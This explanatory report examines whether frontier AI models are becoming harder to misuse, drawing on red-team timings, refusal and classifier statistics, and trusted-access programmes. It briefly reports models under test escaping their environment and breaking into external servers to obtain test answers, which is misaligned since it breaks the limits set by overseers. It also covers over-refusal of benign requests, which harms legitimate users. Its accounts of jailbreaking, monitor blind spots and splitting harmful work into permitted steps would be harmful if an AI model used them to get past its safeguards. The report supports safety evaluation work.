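# Are Frontier AI Models Becoming Harder to Misuse? Safeguards Against Growing Capability

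## What it means for an AI model to be hard to misuse

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. They write and debug software, answer open-ended biology questions better than people with doctorates in the subject, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools. Those abilities also help someone who wants to break into a bank's network or make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop, detect or limit harmful use.

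Some of these safeguards now take far longer to break than they did. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's biology safeguards, but more than seven hours for another system released six months later, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Meanwhile, the models themselves have become capable of much more harm. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows both changes, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model. OpenAI found Astra significantly more resistant to attack than its predecessor. It also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, which none of its earlier models had reached. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how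 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Attacks on Astra's safeguards should therefore fail more often than attacks on its predecessor's, but those that succeed should give the attacker more. Whether this makes Astra harder to misuse depends on whether "harder" refers to how often attacks succeed or how much attackers gain from them.

### Misuse, safeguards and jailbreaks

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, treats misuse and this kind of unrequested harm as separate risk pathways. They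 need partly different remedies, because a model that never oversteps its instructions is still dangerous if the instructions come from a criminal.

Developers stack several layers of protection against misuse, expecting each to fail some of the time. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, usually smaller separate AI systems, screen the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block what looks dangerous. Account monitoring searches a user's activity for patterns of abuse and can lead to a ban. Access limits reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. For example, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the developer Anthropic, explains that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets it with strong safeguards, and a small group of cyber-defence partners gets it with fewer.

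Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download. AISI points out that whoever downloads such a model can switch off the extra monitoring and cheaply remove the refusal training, and that the developer can't patch a weakness afterwards. AISI still sees a case for guarding the leading closed models, because doing so gives defenders time to prepare before malicious users can get a new capability cheaply. The period between the capability's first appearance and that point is called the "adaptation buffer".

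A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic's classifiers block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each.

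Testers differ considerably on how many requests an attack must work on to count as a universal jailbreak. In its timed tests, AISI looks for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers had to produce forbidden output on multiple examples, and that the company then ran the candidate attacks on long hacking benchmarks. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the testers had to meet.

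### Bypass cost, help obtained, and the steps that remain

"Hard to misuse" combines at least three quantities: the time, skill or money needed to bypass the safeguards, how much the model helps someone who has bypassed them, and how much work is still needed, beyond what the model does, to cause actual harm. Misuse gets harder when the safeguards become harder to bypass, when the model helps less, or when more of the work remains outside the model. These changes need not happen together.

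Even the effort needed to bypass a safeguard depends on whether the attacker has to discover a method or can copy one. The first person spends seven hours of expert time discovering an attack. If that person posts the method online, the next user needs almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks therefore gives separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A technique that took months of specialist work to find, and that a trusted tester keeps confidential, gets the lowest score for discoverability, even if it would do great harm in other hands.

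The usual measure of how much a model helps is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other means available. Uplift therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw then, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would give an attacker no uplift today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

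There is little evidence that the best jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, even though jailbreaks often force the model to work from strange or convoluted input. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the strongest universal jailbreak that its automated search had found, with blocking switched off. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. AISI likewise got answers close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An attacker with a strong jailbreak that nothing blocks therefore gets more or less the full ability of the model, and that ability has been rising quickly.

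The steps an attacker must still complete without the model depend on the crime. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, do delicate laboratory work by hand and avoid arrest. For a major cyberattack, such as an intrusion into the international banking system, OpenAI lists technical skill, hardware, budget and the need to evade the target's defences among the things that hold existing attackers back. In July 2026 it judged that GPT-5.6's gains did not necessarily remove these bottlenecks, especially against hardened targets, and in its tests the model could not carry out a complete attack on such a target by itself. Astra received its Critical rating eight weeks later. The remaining steps provide less protection as agents become more capable and take over some of them.

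Gains in a model's capability can offset improvements in its safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that one would-be attacker in ten gets past the safeguards and 1% of those go on to cause serious harm, which makes one success per thousand attackers. If the developer then improves the safeguards tenfold, so that only one attacker in a hundred gets through, but a stronger model raises the later success rate from 1% to 20%, successful misuse doubles to two per thousand.

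More capable models are not necessarily better protected against misuse. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science benchmark with their robustness in a public red-teaming competition, where participants attacked the models as an adversary would. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. This is encouraging because companies can choose to increase that effort, but it also means they can release a very capable model with poor safeguards.

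### Who is attacking, and in which field

The same model can be hard for one person to misuse and easy for another. A skilled professional took seven hours to develop AISI's attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. Novices also have the most to gain from expert answers but are the least able to act on them. A criminal group already has some skill and infrastructure, and may want a model to help it attack more targets. OpenAI designs its safeguards partly against small, moderately skilled groups that attack large numbers of poorly defended targets at once. A state can put almost any amount of effort into bypassing safeguards and employs its own experts, so its uplift comes mainly from speed or from abilities its experts lack.

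Anthropic distinguishes expertise in hacking from expertise in using language models. An experienced hacker may be bad at jailbreaking, and a hobbyist who is very good at it may not know how to use the exploit the model produces.

AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models outside biology. This is partly because of where companies have focused their effort, with some monitoring systems covering only one category of request. A developer can also block a harmful category more easily when it has few innocent uses, and relatively few customers need help with dangerous pathogens. In cybersecurity, however, defenders and attackers do much of the same work, since both must find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it. Anthropic's category of "high-risk dual use" includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's systems to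 find flaws. Legitimate and criminal cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier cannot reliably determine from the text of a request.

Kinds of misuse also differ in how much work they leave to a person. A model can explain a laboratory procedure and diagnose what went wrong, but someone still has to do the lab work. In a computer intrusion, an agent with the right tools can carry out many of the steps itself.

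### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Serious misuse usually takes many exchanges with a model, not one bad answer. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", as the model tries something, reads the result and tries again. For biology, its working hypothesis is that an attacker would also need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many stages.

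Suppose an attack takes 50 turns, and the attacker has a separate 90% chance of beating the safeguards on each one. The chance of succeeding on all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the attacker instead has a 90% chance of getting a universal jailbreak to work, and it then holds for the rest of the task, the whole attack succeeds 90% of the time. AISI's Xander Davies, in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a person can use repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information.

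The result is sensitive to its assumptions. At 99% per turn, the 50-turn chain succeeds about 60% of the time, so most of the protection disappears against a very reliable attacker. The turns may also not be independent, since a phrasing that worked on one turn will probably work on the next. The calculation also assumes that a single block ends the attack. If the attacker can rephrase and continue from the same point, 50 turns at 90% take about 56 attempts on average, which is little deterrent. If every block sends the attacker back to the beginning, the average is more than 1,900 attempts. OpenAI's claim that the effort an attack takes grows exponentially when each turn needs its own jailbreak fits the second case much better than the first.

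Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends largely on what happens after a block. An attacker who retries blocked requests until all 50 turns are complete will trigger the safeguards between five and six times on average, and account monitoring can detect each block. The developer can stop the attack by acting on these detections, unless the attacker can open a new account and resume.

Universal jailbreaks should not always take priority over narrow ones. A narrow jailbreak could expose a critical flaw in software that millions of people run, and Anthropic's severity scale lets assessors raise the rating in that case. Some misuse needs no jailbreak. As OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model for Astra, a user can assemble a harmful project from individually permitted steps spread over several sessions, accounts or products. Such a project takes no effort to bypass safeguards in the usual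 sense, because no single request is one that a safeguard should have stopped.

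## Developers' tests of their own safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results for several of their safeguards, but mostly for one layer at a time. Those results show how often a single layer fails in the developer's own test, which can be very different from how often attackers get past all the layers together.

### Refusal training

Developers collect harmful and harmless requests, then train the model to decline the harmful ones and help with the rest. OpenAI draws its biology examples from real user conversations, synthetic ones and mixtures of the two. It then tests the model on requests from several sources, including red-teamers' attempts and synthetic examples kept out of training. The test requests are severe, dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful work) or benign. The scores below come from the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, where 1 is perfect.

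| Model | Severe: safe response | Dual-use: safe response | Benign: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.4 did better on harmful requests than GPT-5.2, but it also refused about 30% of benign ones. GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on severe requests (0.943, down from 0.958), giving about a third more unsafe answers, but its refusals of benign requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Astra is the first model in the table to do much better on harmful requests without doing much worse on harmless ones. But it refuses twice as many benign biology requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's general claim that Astra is both safer and less prone to unnecessary refusals doesn't hold in biology.

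Jailbreaks are a harder test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. OpenAI ran these tests with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off.

Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. AI attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote them, and OpenAI says it therefore expected those models to score low. Choosing prompts this way can make a newer model look more robust than an older one even when the two are equally robust. If each model resists 90 out of 100 attacks but they fail on different ones, a tester who keeps only the ten attacks that beat the older model will score it at 0% and the newer one at 100%.

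OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra can't have done well merely by learning the habits of the attackers it trained against. Astra also improved in a separate test against attackers that adapt over several turns and were also quite different from those used in training. A model passes that test only if it withstands every attempt. Still, the most useful check on the size of the improvement comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. It tested the safeguarded versions of both models on requests that it had marked for refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of them and Astra refused 82.9%. Astra therefore let through about half as many, which is a real gain but far smaller than the jump from 10.3% to 98.2%. SecureBio also found that Astra allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% against 99%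 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another risk in comparing scores across system cards is that the tests and models may differ. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that the "older model" in a comparison may be a later version of the one it launched. Attackers can also choose whichever settings work best for them, which may not be the ones tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to the model, reports that the company measured safety at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the model that way, but capability at the highest. The card describes its jailbreak results as "directional rather than definitive".

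More capable models don't necessarily refuse harmful requests more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely than Opus 5, a sibling model, to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. If a model wrongly accepts a user's claim to have permission for a break-in, a safeguard outside the model has to catch the mistake.

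### Classifiers on requests, answers and activations

That outside check is usually a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a quick way to build one. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. A language model then generated many example requests and answers of both kinds, including some disguised as jailbreaks. The researchers trained two classifiers on these examples. One screens the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

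In Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak classifiers, 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power. Human testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. The best-known evidence of robustness therefore comes from the prototype, not from the later version that refused less and ran more efficiently. When Anthropic opened the later version to public testing in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

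The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), changed two things. First, a single classifier now checks the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This is more robust but takes a lot of compute if it runs on every message, so the second change was to screen exchanges first with a small classifier called a probe. The probe uses the language model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text and that represent what it is working on. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the larger classifier.

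The combined system used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run the more compute-intensive classifier on all traffic. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38%, which means about 500 wrong refusals per million harmless conversations instead of 3,800. These figures make it practical for a developer to run such a system on every conversation. Red-teamers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours.

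OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations, in GPT-5.6 Sol and in Astra. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reviews the content. The answer then either resumes or stops. Because each model represents ideas differently, OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for every new model.

A classifier also needs a threshold, and where to put it is a policy choice as much as a technical one. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

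- prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are open to the public
- benign use, such as debugging and installing patches

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because they only let through requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that are hard to recognise, but it also blocks more harmless ones.

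Fable 5 can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of refusing it. According to Forrester's research note *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic put the rate of these "fallbacks" at under 5% of sessions when Fable 5 launched. That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and some fallbacks are correct. But a low false-refusal rate in a research paper is a poor guide to users' experience once a company widens the safety margin and extends the safeguards to cybersecurity.

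### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI scans every GPT-5.6 and Astra conversation with a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier first flags messages related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then classifies the flagged material according to OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high enough.

The arrangement saves computing power. It also reduces false alarms, because a harmless message is blocked only if both tiers make a mistake. However, a harmful message gets through if either tier misses it. In a hypothetical case where the topic filter passes 97% of harmful messages to the reasoning model, which recognises 97% of those, the pair catches about 94%.

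OpenAI measures the monitor by its recall, the share of high-risk cases it flags. For GPT-5.6, recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and included borderline examples from real traffic, conversations picked out by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Recall may well be higher on typical harmful requests, but a determined attacker will also look for requests that are hard to classify.

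The breakdown of these figures suggests that the monitor's checks tend to fail together:

| Domain | Recall on the user's prompt | Recall on the model's output | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These calculations assume that the three columns describe the same cases, and that "overall" means at least one of the two checks caught the case. If the checks failed independently, both would miss only 12.3% × 10.3%, or 1.3%, of the biology cases, and about 5% of the cyber cases. The actual miss rates are 5.2% and 19.4%, around four times as high. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the output raises the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point. Most of the cyber prompts that the monitor misses evidently lead to outputs that it also misses.

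A stack of safeguards is much stronger than its parts only if the layers tend to fail on different requests. GPT-5.6 gives unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe biology requests, and the monitor has a 5.2% miss rate. Multiplying these rates doesn't show that only 0.3% of severe requests get through, because they come from different test sets and the two layers may fail on many of the same requests. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that their mistakes will overlap less, but it hasn't published a figure for how much they still overlap.

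Recall also doesn't measure how often a monitor flags harmless activity. A monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for these tests. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. That increase must include both attacks and legitimate security work, but the figure doesn't separate them.

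### Watching accounts

Real-time checks assess a conversation as it happens, while account-level detection looks for patterns that only appear over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to get practical help with a pathogen. In OpenAI's version, an account that reaches a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban it. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one abuser without cutting off the whole product.

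With Astra, OpenAI connected account enforcement to refusal training. It trained the model to follow either a standard refusal boundary or a stricter one, under which the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests. OpenAI applies the stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. This is a sensible way to spare other users the extra refusals, but it works only as well as the risk assessment. The system cards describe how account enforcement works but don't report how well it works, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of abusive accounts it finds, or how quickly.

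Looking for patterns over time also requires keeping data. Forrester notes that Anthropic retains all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and that customers cannot opt out. For a hospital or a law firm, that may be a more serious problem than an occasional refusal.

### Trusted access

With trusted access, a company judges the user rather than the request. This helps most in cybersecurity, where a legitimate tester and a criminal may type the same words. The company can safely allow more once it has checked who the user is and which systems they have permission to test.

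OpenAI runs a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak and a separate one for biology research. A tier called Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders a version of the model with more precise safeguards. OpenAI compared the versions by counting how many tasks of various kinds each completed.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
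| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real and helps defenders decide what to repair first. Astra's safeguards stop almost all work on these exploits for ordinary users. Vetted users can do most of it, and they complete every test task on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. They still face limits on other work, as Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary advanced cyber requests.

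Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos serves the same purpose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a newsletter review of the system card, Mowshowitz notes that the November versions still differ only in their safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had recently expanded both programmes through which organisations apply, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

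These programmes move some of the risk from the classifier to the identity check. An attacker who steals a vetted user's account gets a model that will write exploits on request. OpenAI includes stolen trusted identities in its threat model for Astra, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue. Monitoring continues for trusted users.

### Attacking the whole system

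Since the layers can fail together, the most informative internal tests attack all of them at once. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with the safeguards running. The jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

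The zero result applies only to that one attack. It shows that OpenAI can fix a vulnerability once it knows about it, but provides little evidence about vulnerabilities the search didn't find. AISI's testers found other universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 during the same period, often within hours, though they had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have.

For Astra, OpenAI reran its collection of old attacks and tried systematic variations on them. None produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. A search for entirely new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place for these. One measured part of the search took about 200,000 GPU hours. That figure can't be compared directly with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6, because it excludes the attacking models' computing power and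 because the attackers had become more efficient. GPU hours also measure only effort, and a long search can still miss jailbreaks.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 after finding no universal jailbreaks in testing. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique that had not been tested prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". Like GPT-5.6's zero, this figure does not measure the model's general robustness. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the top grade on its own draft scale, but this does not rule out less severe ones.

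Developers also have an interest in these results. OpenAI designs the tests, decides what counts as a pass, and uses the outcome to decide whether it may release the model. Its full safeguards report and many of its test prompts are confidential. Publishing them would help attackers and let future models train on the answers, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The companies do publish some unfavorable results, including GPT-5.6's slip in biology refusals, its 80.6% cyber recall and Mythos 5.1's weaker handling of harmful requests. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the tests may still miss attacks that nobody at the company has thought of.

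### What stricter blocking costs, and whether it is worth it

Users noticed Fable 5's safeguards immediately. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent the user to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 itself had not changed, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, though some users concluded that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group had found that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to the older model.

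Safeguards also hinder people whose work has nothing to do with security or biology. Anthropic published benchmark scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards account for the difference in scores. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, paddo calculates that Fable lost 5.1 points to cyber safeguards on tasks that involved no cybersecurity. OpenAI likewise warned before Astra's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and might interrupt long-running work with no obvious connection to hacking.

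Developers can avoid blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. If the safeguards still stop as many dangerous requests as before, most of the earlier fallbacks did not improve safety. The drop alone doesn't show that they do, because a classifier that simply became more lenient would also produce fewer fallbacks.

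The argument for blocking more than necessary is that answering a dangerous request can do far more harm than refusing a harmless one. A student who is wrongly blocked loses a few minutes or gets a slightly worse answer from an older model, while a wrongly answered request could, in the worst case, contribute to an epidemic or the failure of a power grid. Classifiers can't yet cleanly separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, so a developer that wants to catch nearly all the dangerous ones has to accept many false alarms. The argument is stronger for more capable models, because each dangerous request they answer gives an attacker more help. It is also stronger in biology, where few customers need the blocked material.

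In cybersecurity, the objection is that false alarms also cause harm, because a flaw that a defender fails to find after a model refuses to help stays open to attackers. Anthropic accepts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use cyber abilities was a net benefit because its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, but added that this advantage might shrink. Astra reached the Critical level two months later, which weakens the argument for helping everyone with exploits, though not the argument for helping everyone with repairs.

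Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 roughly follows that line. Any user may ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 restricted, but the safeguards still block dual-use requests that Anthropic considers risky. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. The weakness of this compromise is that an attacker can find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and then use another model to exploit it.

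Trusted access is supposed to remove the dilemma by giving defenders separate access, and the Daybreak figures suggest that it mostly works for those who are admitted. At Astra's launch, though, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with wider access to follow in phases. A bank with a security department can wait for approval or negotiate it, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software is less likely to have applied, and may have the most flaws to fix.

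## How long expert testers need to break the safeguards

A developer's own testers can only try the attacks they think of, so companies also invite outsiders to attack their systems. The time skilled outsiders need gives a rough idea of how much work an attacker faces. The best-known figures come from AISI, whose testers pose as attackers in cooperation with the leading AI companies. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, so the useful information is how long each one took.

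### Ten minutes against seven hours

In its most quoted comparison, AISI looked at two unnamed leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For each model, an expert looked for a single attack that would make it comply with most requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the first model took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The second required a new attack, which took more than seven hours to develop. The two attacks worked about equally well.

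AISI's "40x" comes from dividing seven hours by 10 minutes, which gives 42. It compares expert working time, and doesn't mean that the second model gives harmful answers 40 times less often or that 40 times fewer people can misuse it. The two times also measure different kinds of work, since the first expert only had to find and apply an existing public attack while the second had to invent one. If the first developer had blocked the public attack just before the test, the first expert would also have had to invent one, and the ratio might have been far smaller. Blocking known attacks is still progress, because someone with little skill is much more likely to copy an attack than to invent one.

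Because each model was tested only once, chance could also have strongly affected the results. If we assume for simplicity that an expert has the same chance of finding a working attack in every minute of the search, the chance that one search lasts at least *r* times as long as another on an equally robust model is 1/(1+*r*). For a 42-fold gap that is 1 in 43, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the true ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval under the same assumption of about 1.1 to 1,600.

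Two models are also too few to establish a trend. AISI chose which pair to show, the models may come from different companies, and biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects. In mid-2026, AISI's testers were still breaking a leading model's cyber safeguards within hours. If the time needed had kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would have risen 1,600-fold in a year, from seven hours to 11,200 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

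The absolute figure matters as well as the ratio. Seven hours, less than a working day, will put off someone acting on impulse, but it is a small part of the effort for a group that already has someone with the right skills and expects to spend months on an attack.

### Differences between companies, subjects and types of access

Jailbreaking times can also differ widely between models of about the same age, though less than between the two in AISI's comparison. Davies said in his talk that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. AISI reports a similar contrast between two recent models on biological misuse requests, and says some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

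How long a jailbreak takes can depend more on the subject of the request than on which company made the model. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Someone who read only the biology result would badly overestimate how well the model was protected overall. Safeguards can be patchy even within one subject. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

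Expert testers broke open-weight models very quickly, about as quickly as the less well-defended closed models. AISI doesn't give a time in minutes for the open-weight models. It warns that a closed model can become easier to attack when its developer lets customers retrain it or offers a version without some of the usual safeguards.

The seven-hour result therefore comes from an unusually well-defended case. An attacker who can choose between models needs only the time it takes to break the least protected one that is good enough for the job.

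### Cybersecurity tests in 2026

In 2026 the published tests focused on cybersecurity, where breaking a model's safeguards takes longer than in biology. Testers in cybersecurity often looked for a jailbreak that would last through a long agentic task, while those in biology could count a set of harmful answers as success.

AISI needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A configuration problem then prevented it from verifying OpenAI's fix.

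AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's release in July, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to reduce its scores on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

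That expectation is reasonable given the results. If OpenAI's fixes had removed a weakness that the jailbreaks shared, AISI should eventually have had a round in which it found none. Each round may still have taken longer than the one before, which would be a sign of progress, but OpenAI doesn't say how long each round took.

Anthropic had expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it didn't expect them to be perfect. AISI tested the launch version in June. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about subjects such as exploitation. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent. Testing was still under way when Anthropic published the results, and by then the testers could not reliably get the model to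 complete a long task.

Testers got a harmful answer from Fable 5 within hours but never got it to complete a full agentic attack, so whether it met Anthropic's target depends on which of these counts as a break. The results don't establish that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6, even though AISI did get GPT-5.6 to complete long tasks. AISI warned against such comparisons because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, and it described the results as interim.

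Private testers had more trouble with the Fable safeguards. They mostly tested a very similar set on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. One company, Trajectory Labs, got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt an attack it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. The approach didn't produce a universal jailbreak. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed.

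Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, according to Anthropic. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

Four private organisations began attacking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early June and continued for more than a month. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it dealt with all of them before launch. For GPT-6 Astra, which had stronger refusal training, OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work.

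This is good evidence that Astra was harder to break, but the testers may also have had less help. GPT-5.6's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The description of the Astra tests mentions only feedback on which requests the safeguards blocked and at what stage. OpenAI's internal teams, who could see more, did find new jailbreaks in Astra. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the private testers worked, so the result can't be expressed in hours of testing.

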